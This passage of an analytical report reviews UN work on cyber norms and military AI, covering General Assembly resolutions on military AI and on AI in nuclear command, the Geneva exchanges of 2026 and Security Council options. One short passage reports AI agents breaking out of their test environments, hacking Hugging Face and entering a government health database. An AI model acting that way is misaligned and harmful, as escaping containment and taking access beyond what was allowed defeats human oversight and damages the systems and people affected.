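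Norms may also take effect slowly, through routine government work. Costa Rica, Kenya, Brazil and Sri Lanka have given examples of how they built the norms into domestic policy. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware crippled several ministries. The following year, states included ransomware in an OEWG report, which made it easier to raise such attacks as a matter of international security as well as crime.

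A norm also doesn't have to be legally binding to work. Lewis gives the example of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among states that limits exports of missiles and related technology. It is voluntary, yet members have rarely broken its rules. They broadly agree that the spread of missiles is dangerous, and they share intelligence to check what is happening.

### The case that they do not

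Cyberspace lacks both advantages. Lewis argues that no major power is willing to give up offensive cyber operations, and perhaps as many as fifty countries can now conduct them. States have no agreed way to verify compliance, and he considers outside inspection technically difficult and politically unacceptable. He calls the lack of accountability the main problem with the norms.

States disagree about who should decide whether a breach has occurred. In the OEWG, the United States, Germany, France and Switzerland stressed that attribution is each state's own decision, or described how they make it. Cuba, China and Pakistan suggested an impartial international mechanism. Russia wanted accusers to prove their claims with "undisputable technical facts". According to Kastelic, the OEWG's final report omits this discussion.

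Consequences for breaking the norms have also been weak. Russia and Iran were already under heavy sanctions in 2022, so new penalties for cyberattacks added little. Governments mostly cite the norms against their rivals, who can easily dismiss the accusations as politics. The norms also leave out espionage, which is much of what states' hackers do.

On present evidence, the norms have changed how governments accuse one another more than how they attack. This still matters, because accusations can help a victim gain support and justify sanctions. But it is much less than the restraint the experts hoped for in 2015.

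### What would settle the argument?

Researchers could test the norms' effect by comparing operations that the norms rule out with similar ones that they allow. If the norms work, attacks that shut down infrastructure in peacetime should become rarer relative to spying and pre-positioning. Researchers would have to use the same sources throughout and allow for changes in detection. The eleventh norm offers another test, because it protects emergency response teams but not other cybersecurity offices. If attackers spare these teams but still hit other offices that are equally useful targets, the norm is a plausible reason.

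Fear of retaliation could also produce some of the same patterns. A state may leave the American power grid alone because it worries about what the United States would do in return. The treatment of weaker countries is a better test, because countries like Albania and Tonga can do little to punish a powerful attacker. If states with the ability and motive to attack such countries still left the hospitals and electricity supplies there alone, deterrence would be a poor explanation.

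Evidence from inside governments would be better still. A legal memo or military order showing that officials cancelled an operation because of the norms would be much stronger evidence than another speech endorsing them, but such documents usually stay secret for decades. A government's denial that it carried out an operation is much weaker evidence. It may show that the government recognises the norms, but a government that wants to keep its operations secret would deny them anyway.

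Meyer (2026) lists two proposals from the foundation ICT4Peace that could make it easier to tell whether the norms have changed what states do. In one, states would submit their cyber operations abroad to peer review. In the other, governments would publicly promise not to attack civilian critical infrastructure. Peer review would be valuable but is unlikely, since few governments would discuss secret operations with their rivals. The promise is more realistic. If governments made it without an exception for attacks they considered lawful, it would also avoid one weakness of the sixth norm.

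## What has the First Committee decided about military AI?

The First Committee has decided much less about military AI than about cyber operations. Since 2024 it has affirmed that international law applies to military AI, asked for governments' views and arranged a three-day meeting. It has no list of norms for military AI like the eleven for cyberspace. In a separate text, it went further and demanded that humans keep control of the systems used to command nuclear weapons, but most nuclear-armed states voted against the text.

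By the end of 2025 the Assembly had adopted three resolutions on these subjects. The table gives votes for, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | Subject | First Committee | Plenary | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239, December 2024 | Military AI | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | Russia |
| 80/58, December 2025 | Military AI | 166–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Russia, United States |
| 80/23, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

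### Summits and a declaration

Before 2024, governments discussed military AI in several smaller groups outside the UN, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The best known were the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The first was in The Hague in February 2023 and the second in Seoul in September 2024. Each produced a non-binding text that governments could endorse. China endorsed the first text but not the second, and the organisers did not invite Russia to the first summit.

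At the Hague summit, the United States announced its own document, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though it is not legally binding either. The endorsing states say, among other things, that senior officials should oversee the riskiest uses of military AI, and that armed forces should test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

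Agreement is easier at a summit because the host can choose the guests and steer the text. But governments that stayed away or weren't invited have little reason to accept the result. South Korea told the First Committee in 2024 that it and the Netherlands wanted to bring many countries into the discussion. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain* traces their UN draft directly to the two summits.

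### What resolution 79/239 contains

The Netherlands, South Korea and twenty other states submitted the draft resolution on military AI in October 2024. The circulated list of sponsors includes France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not Russia or China. The committee approved the draft on 6 November. On 24 December the UN General Assembly plenary adopted it as resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), with the sponsors' text unchanged.

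An Assembly resolution has a preamble, which gives the background and reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, which contain the decisions. This one has nine operative paragraphs.

The General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to "matters governed by it" at every stage of a military AI system's life, and it named the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law as parts of that law. In the resolution's preamble, the stages of a system's life run from "pre-design" to decommissioning.

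The phrase "matters governed by it" makes the paragraph slightly circular, because it leaves open which matters those are. States with very different answers could all vote for the paragraph. If an army uses AI to pick targets in a war, humanitarian law clearly governs the attack. Some of that law also covers development, such as the rule in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions that parties must check whether a new weapon would be lawful while they are still studying or developing it. But it is much less clear what international law requires of an engineer choosing training data for a logistics program.

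In paragraphs 2 to 5, the Assembly encouraged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, keep assessing its effects on peace, and hold exchanges on its responsible use. It also encouraged UN staff to raise awareness using only voluntary contributions, so these paragraphs required no new money from the UN budget.

In paragraph 6, the Assembly resolved to "bridge the divides" between countries and called on states to voluntarily share knowledge and good practice with developing countries.

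Only paragraphs 7 to 9 of the resolution required anyone to do anything. In them, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, international organisations, the Red Cross, campaign groups, scientists and industry. He was to summarise the states' views in a report, list existing and proposed norms, and concentrate on subjects other than lethal autonomous weapons, which have their own talks. The Assembly also put military AI on the next year's agenda.

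The preamble lists the risks, including an arms race, miscalculation, escalation, a lower threshold for starting a conflict, and the spread of military AI to non-state groups. The sponsors also mentioned bias in data and algorithms. For instance, a targeting program trained mostly on one population might misjudge who is a fighter in another. The sponsors also noted that AI could help armed forces comply with humanitarian law and protect civilians.

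The preamble also describes responsible military AI as "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy", and as AI that armed forces use in compliance with international law. The text does not define these adjectives, and they caused much of the later argument.

The resolution does not ban any use of AI or provide for inspections, and it does not mention nuclear weapons. Human control over the use of force appears only in the preamble, as one of the safeguards states need. The list of risks does not include a system acting outside human control.

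The resolution also excludes AI "in the civilian domain". This limit is sensible for a disarmament committee but hard to apply to general-purpose models. Suppose a company trains a language model for office work and an air force later adapts it to summarise intelligence reports. The resolution clearly covers the air force's use, but it is unclear whether it also covers the company's original design and testing, which may determine how reliable the model is.

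### Objections from opponents and supporters

Only Russia and North Korea voted against the draft in committee, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The plenary vote was 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the General Assembly's record.

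Russia and Belarus explained their position most fully a year later, when the committee considered the follow-up draft. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records Russia describing both texts as an attempt to promote an "exclusively Western approach". Russia argued that humanitarian law does not require AI to be human-centred or trustworthy, and that states had never agreed on these criteria. It complained that the sponsors exaggerated the risks and favoured the REAIM summits, which it called non-inclusive. In its view, AI in weapons can make errors and miscalculations less likely.

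Russia and Belarus wanted the UN Disarmament Commission to deal with military AI instead. All UN members belong to this body, which discusses disarmament and makes recommendations. Russia said using the Commission would avoid extra cost. The Commission also works by consensus, so Russia could block any recommendation there.

Belarus added that the text did not clearly define its key concepts, and Iran thought it too early to say that international law fully applied to AI. Iran argued that after 25 years of cyber talks, states still disagreed about how international law applies in cyberspace. That is true, but it is a weak reason to leave the law out. States disagree about how the law applies to many kinds of warfare without concluding that it might not apply at all.

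Some supporters also had complaints. Mexico voted for the 2025 text but objected to its repeated use of "responsible" before states had agreed on what the word meant. It thought the sponsors had decided the meaning themselves, and that countries already using military AI had an advantage in the discussion. Russia made a similar complaint, but it is more persuasive coming from Mexico, which wanted the committee to address the subject.

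Mexico and Egypt wanted a stronger text than the sponsors offered. Mexico regretted the resistance to clear language on meaningful human control. Egypt, a member of the core group that worked on the resolution, said that references to human control should not be "thinned out", and that the benefits of military AI should not get the same weight as its dangers. The sponsors had critics on both sides, and strengthening the passages on human control to satisfy Egypt and Mexico might have lost them votes among states with advanced armed forces.

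### The Secretary-General's report

In June 2025, António Guterres published the report that the Assembly had requested. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin from the Swedish research institute SIPRI, describes it as the first report on military AI by a UN Secretary-General.

The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (A/80/78, 2025) summarises the opportunities and challenges governments saw and catalogues existing and proposed norms. The submissions are in an annex. Russia sent a detailed one even though it had voted against requesting the report.

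Guterres summarised the states' views "without prejudice to their individual positions", so including a point in his summary did not commit any government to it. The reports of the cyber expert groups, by contrast, needed every expert's agreement. Negotiators can use the summary as a list of options, but states have not yet agreed to any of them.

Guterres also recommended that states begin a dedicated and inclusive process on military AI, which he did not have the power to start himself. The Netherlands and South Korea followed this recommendation only in part, proposing a short meeting in their next draft.

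### Resolution 80/58 and the American reversal

The 2025 draft's main addition was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. States would discuss the Secretary-General's report, existing and proposed norms, and possible next steps. UNODA would then give the First Committee a written factual summary. The Dutch delegate called this a "step by step approach" that allowed for some states being ready to move quickly while others were still working out national policies. The sponsors did not assume a fixed endpoint.

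One paragraph of the draft opened the exchanges to all states, the Red Cross, universities, campaign groups and industry. Russia opposed that paragraph and the one creating the meeting. It predicted that delegations would repeat familiar positions and asked who would approve the final summary. The committee voted separately on more than a dozen paragraphs and kept them all.

States voted 144 to one for the paragraph on international law, with 12 abstentions, more than on any other paragraph whose result the transcript records. Much of the disagreement was over its reference to human rights law. India (2025) voted for the resolution but abstained on the two paragraphs that mention human rights law. It argued that humanitarian law governs armed conflict, that India accepts no human rights obligations in armed conflict, and that human rights law is outside the First Committee's remit.

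In 1996, by contrast, the International Court of Justice held that the main treaty on civil and political rights still protects people in wartime, although humanitarian law determines when a killing in combat is arbitrary. The dispute matters for AI because human rights law, which covers privacy and discrimination, might for example restrict how an army collects personal data for a targeting system.

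The committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the vote as 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions, though the chair announced 163 in favour, according to the transcript. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

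The United States had sponsored the 2024 draft. Explaining its new position, it said that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It thought the resolution risked leading to centralised global control over a critical technology and over American forces. It was still willing to discuss military AI with other countries outside the UN.

American policy had changed much more than the text. The United States also rejected the new text's reference to human rights law, for example, although the draft it had sponsored a year earlier named human rights law in its first operative paragraph. Klare connects the reversal to President Trump's call for the United States to win a race for global dominance in AI, and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls would hold their companies back.

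The American warning is greatly exaggerated as a description of resolution 80/58. The Secretariat's estimates for the Geneva meeting add up to about $78,000, mostly for conference services, and no Assembly resolution can bind American forces. But the warning was mainly about where the talks might lead, which the sponsors had deliberately left open. The UN's cyber talks also began with a request for governments' views and eventually became permanent, so a government that wants no UN role at all has some reason to object at the first step.

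### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

UN members met on 15–17 June 2026 to discuss military AI. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend.

Experts from governments and universities explained how armed forces already use AI. For example, the Maven Smart System helped US forces identify targets during the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran earlier in the year, and decision-support software recommends courses of action to commanders. Many participants feared that such tools speed up combat and leave people less time to think, which could lead to unintended escalation and more civilian deaths. They also worried about errors and malfunctions, and about whether armed forces would still comply with humanitarian law.

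Proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information or a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. The participants did not reach consensus on what to do, but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful.

This was a modest result, though the Assembly had not asked the meeting to negotiate anything. The American absence was probably a greater loss than the lack of consensus. The United States has recently used AI to choose targets on a large scale, and the other delegations could not ask it what had gone well or badly.

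In *AI in the Military Domain*, an assessment from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) see the exchanges as a possible first step towards one permanent forum on military AI and related issues. Such a forum could include every state and bring order to overlapping initiatives. Vestner and Cleobury expect creating one to be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to make norms together.

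At the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, only 35 of the roughly 80 states present signed the recommendations, as Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence*. The REAIM summits had been the main forum for discussing military AI before 2024.

UNIDIR opened a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security that summer, with money from all five permanent members of the Security Council. In October its director, Robin Geiss, announced a new forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, along with voluntary guidelines for the defence industry, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. The United States and Russia helped fund the centre even though both had voted against the Assembly's resolution. They may find a research centre easier to accept because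 it cannot adopt rules, even by a majority vote.

### The 2026 draft

The Netherlands and South Korea submitted a third draft resolution to the First Committee in autumn 2026. The committee approved it on 30 October with 171 votes in favour, the most so far, according to an article on the South Korean government's website (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*).

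The new draft provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. This sounds more organised than the informal exchanges in Geneva, but it is not a negotiation. The draft also keeps the word "responsible", despite the objections from Russia, Iran and Mexico.

The plenary adopted each of the two earlier texts within seven weeks of the committee's vote, by a similar margin. Support in committee rose from 165 to 171 votes, which shows that American opposition has not led other states to abandon the subject. The increase is weaker evidence of what further commitments those states would accept, because a vote for more discussion obliges a government to do very little.

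### AI in nuclear command

A different group of states wrote the resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico as the draft's main sponsors. None has nuclear weapons, and all six have joined the treaty that bans them.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the computers that process the warnings, and the links through which leaders give orders to their nuclear forces. AI could help in many parts of this system, for instance by sorting sensor data faster than a human crew can.

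An AI system could also mislead the people in charge. Klare (2025) notes experts' warnings that false or corrupted data could "poison" such a system. It might then mistake something harmless for a missile launch, and a president who has the final decision but only minutes to make it might order a strike in response.

The First Committee had approved the draft by 1 November 2025, when NHK published *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The plenary adopted it a month later as resolution 80/23. The Assembly "demanded" that "human control and oversight" continue over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. "Demanded" is much stronger than "encourages", which resolution 79/239 used, but it is no more binding.

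Nine states voted against the resolution: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having them. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

Some opponents had already endorsed the principle of human control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. The objections probably had more to do with this particular text and where it came from than with the principle.

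Klare attributes the US vote to the same hostility to international controls on AI that motivated its vote on resolution 80/58. That hostility cannot explain the French and British votes, because both countries had sponsored the broader resolution in 2024 and did not oppose its successor.

The sponsors' wider aims are a better explanation for those two. By linking human control to the elimination of nuclear weapons, they made a safety measure part of a disarmament argument that France and Britain have long resisted. The vote totals fit this reading, as 119 states voted for a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons and 118 voted for the AI text on the same day. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from an Indian think tank, also identifies the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's main limits.

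The scope of the demand may also have mattered. A nuclear-armed state can fairly easily promise that a human will decide whether to launch, since that doesn't restrict the rest of the system. Resolution 80/23 covers the whole system, including early warning and communications. Governments keep these systems secret and may want to automate parts of them, so they are unlikely to welcome other states' views on how to run them.

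Yet the broader wording addresses the more realistic danger, which is that a leader acts on a false warning. A rule about only the final launch decision would do little to prevent this, and few people expect a government to hand that decision to a computer anyway. Nuclear-armed states could address part of the danger of false warnings without accepting the sponsors' views on disarmament, for example by promising to confirm any AI-generated warning with a separate system that does not use AI.

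## What has the Security Council done about AI, and could it share the work?

The Security Council took up AI faster than cyber operations. Its first meeting devoted to cybersecurity, in 2016, was informal, and it didn't hold a formal one until more than four years later. It started on AI with a formal briefing in July 2023 and had held two more formal meetings on the subject by September 2025.

| Date | Convenor | Subject | Format |
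|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks for international peace | Formal briefing |
| December 2023 | Albania, United Arab Emirates | Hate speech and disinformation | Arria-formula |
| December 2024 | United States | AI in general | Formal briefing |
| April 2025 | Greece, with France, South Korea and several states outside the Council | Safe and trustworthy AI for peace | Arria-formula |
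| September 2025 | South Korea | AI in general | Open debate |
| September 2026 | France | Risks from the most advanced AI | Formal briefing |

None of the five meetings up to the end of 2025 led to a Council text on AI, and accounts of the French briefing don't mention one either.

Elected members were mainly responsible for getting the Council to discuss cyber threats, but three of the five permanent members have convened formal meetings on AI. China's informal meeting on emerging technologies in May 2021 had also covered AI, according to *Science and Technology at the United Nations Security Council (Part 2)* (Umayam and Niederberger, 2024). Russia has organised none of these meetings. AI was probably an easier subject to start with, because members can debate its opportunities and risks without accusing anyone, whereas a debate on cyberattacks soon turns to who carried them out.

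Council members met on AI at least twice more in 2026. On 2 September they held a closed dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. On 24 November they discussed AI and drones in war, and António Guterres told them that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

### The briefing on frontier AI

On 23 September 2026, while it was president of the Council, France held its briefing on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls the briefing the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

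The meeting followed an incident in July, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

France argued that AI belongs in the Council because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Four people from outside government then briefed the members. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their main proposals:

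- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, and secure channels for warning others about new vulnerabilities.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways to verify that states keep them.
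- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of what their AI agents do. He also wanted wider use of open-source AI, so that a few companies and countries do not control the technology.

Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported.

Most of these ideas concern standards and reporting, which other bodies could develop just as well and with more countries taking part. But the Council can bind every state at once, which would clearly help with a ban on AI-designed biological weapons, and perhaps with licensing, since a developer could otherwise move to a country that requires no licence.

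### The presidential statement of October 2024

The Council has come closest to a text on AI with a presidential statement of 21 October 2024, S/PRST/2024/6, on how scientific developments affect peace and security. Switzerland, then an elected member, introduced the subject at an Arria-formula meeting in May and wrote the statement. The Council adopted it at a briefing Switzerland organised during its presidency.

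The final text is very general. Members agreed that scientific developments must be consistent with international law, and took note of the Assembly's work. They recognised that advances in different fields can combine to speed up new capabilities, which brings both promise and risk. They also committed to take scientific advances into account "more systematically", but only where appropriate, within the Council's mandate, and when they affect international peace.

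Earlier drafts were more practical. According to Security Council Report, negotiators apparently removed four things:

- encouragement to the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances, where appropriate, in his reports on situations before the Council;
- references to expert advice and partnerships with scientists, which would have given members better evidence;
- a commitment to anticipate the effects of scientific developments as well as take them into account;
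- a mention of peace operations, early warning, and conflict prevention and resolution as areas where the Council would do this.

Security Council Report does not name the Council member that asked to cut the language on peace operations and conflict prevention. The request would fit Russia's views, since Russia said at the adoption meeting that the Council "should not encroach" on the Assembly's special committee on peacekeeping. But other members may have had the same concern.

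The negotiators left in a promise to pay attention to science but removed most of the ways to carry it out. Covering scientific advances in the Secretary-General's reports would have informed members whether or not that month's president was interested. The negotiators also removed the commitment to anticipate, although Switzerland still called its briefing "Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security". That commitment mattered because the risks of a new technology may become obvious only after many people are using it, when they are harder to contain.

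The wider UN membership can be just as cautious. In September 2024, governments dropped a draft action on the misuse of digital technologies from the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation. The draft action included a call to identify and address the risks of military AI.

The Council finds it easier to agree on technology that helps with work it already does. In August 2021 it adopted a presidential statement on technology in peacekeeping, after a debate organised by India. Umayam and Niederberger warn that broadly framed meetings can become vague and confrontational, and contrast them with meetings tied to an established part of the Council's mandate. The Council could take up AI in the same way, as a tool for its existing work. UN missions in Cyprus and the Central African Republic are already developing AI agents to search their records or help with analysis.

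### Does AI belong in the Council?

Russia raised the most basic doubt in September 2025, when it questioned how AI, as a broad theme, relates to the Council's mandate and said that larger, more inclusive forums should discuss it. The doubt has some merit, because the Charter gives the Council disputes and threats to deal with, and a general-purpose technology is neither. But the Council has long discussed broad themes such as the protection of civilians. Russia's preference for inclusive forums is also less convincing because it voted against the First Committee's resolutions on military AI.

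A year later, at the French briefing, Russia's deputy ambassador said that human control over AI was the first priority but that each state should set its own controls. Shang and Tan reported this in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua article.

Brazil accepts a limited role for the Council. It said in July 2023 that the Council should stay vigilant and be ready to respond to incidents involving AI. But it warned that concentrating the discussion in the Council would treat AI too much as a security matter. Most uses of AI are civilian, and many countries care at least as much about getting access to the technology as about its dangers. Most of those countries would have no vote in the Council on either question. Brazil took much the same position on cyber threats.

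The United States objects more to what the talks might produce than to holding them in the Council. The Biden administration convened the December 2024 briefing, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. At the French meeting, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Moving the work back to the First Committee would not resolve this objection, since the United States also voted against the committee's 2025 resolutions.

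China is more open to a Council role. In the September 2025 debate, it called for ethical norms and accountability and urged the Council to prioritize AI misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks.

Other governments want the Council to follow AI regularly. Slovenia has asked for AI risks to go on the Council's agenda and for regular briefings by the Secretary-General. Mozambique wanted regular briefings and reports on scientific advances in general, and Somalia wanted the Council to monitor emerging AI threats. Singapore went further and suggested the Council could coordinate the international response to conflicts that AI has made worse.

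The case for regular reports is fairly strong. As with cyber threats, the Council discusses AI only when a member arranges a meeting. A yearly report would give all fifteen members the same facts before a crisis. It would create no rules, so it should not trouble governments that want the Assembly to write them. But members removed a milder version of this idea from Switzerland's drafts.

### Applying the Assembly's rules, as with small arms

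The UN's work on small arms, which Security Council Report uses as a comparison for cyber threats, offers one way to divide the work on AI. In July 2001, states at a conference called by the Assembly adopted a programme of action against the illegal trade in small arms. They agreed to tighten national regulation, manage stockpiles, mark and trace weapons, and help one another. They also promised to help carry out the Council's arms embargoes and encouraged the Council to consider including the disarmament of former fighters in peacekeeping mandates.

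In many conflicts, the Security Council has banned arms supplies to particular countries and groups, appointed experts to trace smuggling routes, and in some cases imposed travel bans and asset freezes on people who broke an embargo. Its missions in Liberia, Haiti, Côte d'Ivoire and elsewhere have helped to disarm fighters and return them to civilian life.

The Council took much longer to agree on small arms as a subject in itself. It first debated them in September 1999, adopted six presidential statements by 2007, and then largely dropped the subject for several years. It passed its first general resolution on small arms in September 2013, fourteen years after the first debate and twelve after the programme of action. The Council first met on AI in 2023, so on the same timetable it would adopt a resolution on AI in 2037.

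The Council began practical work before that resolution, and even before the programme of action. It imposed an arms embargo in Sierra Leone in 1998 and gave its mission there disarmament tasks in October 1999, a month after the first debate. It could therefore start dealing with AI in particular conflicts long before it agrees on anything general. For example, it could ban the supply of AI targeting software to an armed group already under embargo, and ask the experts who monitor the embargo to find out where the group gets it.

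AI would be harder to handle than small arms. The Assembly had a detailed programme on small arms, but the First Committee has not yet agreed on any norms for military AI that the Council could apply. A program is also harder to trace or intercept than a shipment of guns with serial numbers, because anyone with a copy can send it abroad in minutes. An embargo would probably work better on drones and specialised chips than on software.

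This approach would only require the permanent members to refrain from vetoing the sanctions or the mission in the conflict concerned, not to agree on AI in general. That is possible where no permanent member is protecting one of the parties. The approach would do nothing about the permanent members' own use of AI in war, such as in the American strikes on Iran.

### Writing the rules itself, as in resolution 1540

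The Council has sometimes made general rules on its own. In April 2004 it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, on keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It acted under Chapter VII, so the main duties bind every UN member. States must:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to make, obtain or use these weapons;
- pass and enforce laws that prohibit such attempts;
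- control the relevant materials, for example by guarding them and checking exports.

The Council also set up a committee to follow how states carry this out.

India, Pakistan and others objected that Resolution 1540 was legislation. The Council normally imposes sanctions in response to a particular crisis and can lift them when the crisis is over. The resolution created general duties with no end date, much as a treaty does, except that no government could refuse to join. Fifteen governments made the rules for everyone, and each of the five with a veto could block anything that affected its own weapons. Pakistan, which had a Council seat, voted for the resolution despite its doubts.

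Supporters replied that existing treaties dealt mainly with states and left a dangerous gap. Early in 2004, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had admitted passing nuclear technology to other countries, with the help of a network of private suppliers. A new treaty would have taken years and might not have covered the countries where the risk was greatest.

The legal case for the Council is fairly good, because Article 39 does not require a threat to be confined to one place. The political objection is harder to answer. Once states accept that the Council can legislate on terrorists and nuclear weapons, it may try to legislate on subjects where they agree much less.

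In the September 2025 debate, Morocco suggested that the Council could consider a similar approach to AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors.

A new resolution would have to add something to Resolution 1540. That resolution already covers a terrorist who uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, because its prohibition applies whatever tools the terrorist uses. The Council would add more by regulating access to the AI itself. It could, for instance, require governments to make companies protect their most capable models from theft and test whether those models would help someone build a weapon.

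The Council would then have to define which models are dangerous. In 2004 it could build on treaties that defined chemical weapons and on established lists of nuclear materials. No treaty defines dangerous AI models, and a definition could soon be out of date. Governments also cannot recall an open model that people around the world have already downloaded. Strict controls on publishing models would also conflict with Delangue's plea for more open-source AI.

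This approach requires the most from the permanent members. The resolution would pass only if none of them vetoed it, and all five would have to accept binding duties on their own companies. Those duties would affect the United States and China most, because the leading developers are there. China's concern about terrorists gives it a reason to agree. Russia might like that each state writes its own laws under resolution 1540. For the United States, accepting a binding international rule on AI is difficult to reconcile with Kratsios's warning. However, a narrow rule about terrorists and biological weapons would be the easiest kind to defend at home.

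Security Council members may struggle to agree on new technology even when the subject is terrorism. In September 2026, they prepared a non-binding presidential statement for the 25th anniversary of the 9/11 attacks. The negotiations were reportedly tense, partly because of language on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) for 11 September. Egypt has said that the Council should not legislate on cyber matters, and it would have at least as much reason to oppose a binding resolution on AI.

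### An informal expert group

In March 2026, Security Council Report proposed an informal expert group on technology, peace and security. One or more Council members could set it up without a resolution, a presidential statement or every member's consent. Members' diplomats would meet UN staff and outside specialists to discuss how AI, cyber operations and other technologies affect the conflicts on the Council's agenda.

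The United Kingdom started a similar group on the protection of civilians in 2009. It usually meets before the Council renews a peacekeeping mandate, hears from the UN's humanitarian office and others, and considers what the Council might do. It does not negotiate texts, but it has helped members include the protection of civilians more consistently in their decisions. Germany and other members started a group on climate and security in 2020, also without a formal decision.

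The idea led to a new informal group on technology, peace and security within eight months. Global Issues reports that the group first met on 18 November 2026.

The group could fix some of the Council's weaknesses in dealing with AI. *Aware but Unwired*, published that September by the Center on International Cooperation, identifies five. Members lack regular access to technical expertise, and they consider AI inconsistently when they discuss particular countries. An expert group is well suited to fixing both problems. It would be less help in establishing who is responsible for harm involving AI, or in settling when AI creates a threat to the peace under Article 39. The Council has also been slow to adopt AI in its own work, and the group could at least pass on what UN missions have learned.

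The group needs almost no cooperation from the permanent members, since none of them can veto it and any that dislikes it can stay away. But its discussions do not represent the Council's view and oblige nobody to act. If it recommends that a mission monitor AI-enabled attacks on civilians, the Council must still put that task in a mandate, which any permanent member can veto. Whether such tasks start to appear in mandates will be a better measure of the group's success than how many meetings it holds.

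The Assembly could also help to connect its work with the Council's. Security Council Report suggests that the Assembly use its yearly resolution on ICTs to ask the Secretary-General how the two bodies could complement each other's work. The First Committee could put the same request in its resolution on military AI. No permanent member could veto the request there, though the Council would be free to ignore the answer.

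## Is military AI following the path that cyber took?

The Assembly's work on military AI has started much as its cyber work did. In both cases, the first resolution asked governments for their views, the Secretary-General reported back the next year, and the sponsors proposed a new draft resolution each autumn. Military AI got its own UN meeting within 18 months of the first resolution, while the first group of cyber experts did not meet until 2004. But the cyber experts had to try to agree on a report, and the participants in the military AI meeting, held in Geneva in June 2026, did not.

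### The cyber timetable applied to AI

The table measures each step from the first cyber resolution in 1998, then adds the same number of years to 2024.

| Step | Cyber | Years from first resolution | Same interval from 2024 | Military AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert group meets | 2004 | 6 | 2030 | No |
| First consensus report | 2010 | 12 | 2036 | No |
| Agreement that international law applies | 2013 | 15 | 2039 | Yes, in 2024, by a vote |
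| Eleven norms | 2015 | 17 | 2041 | No |
| Permanent body | 2026 | 28 | 2052 | No |

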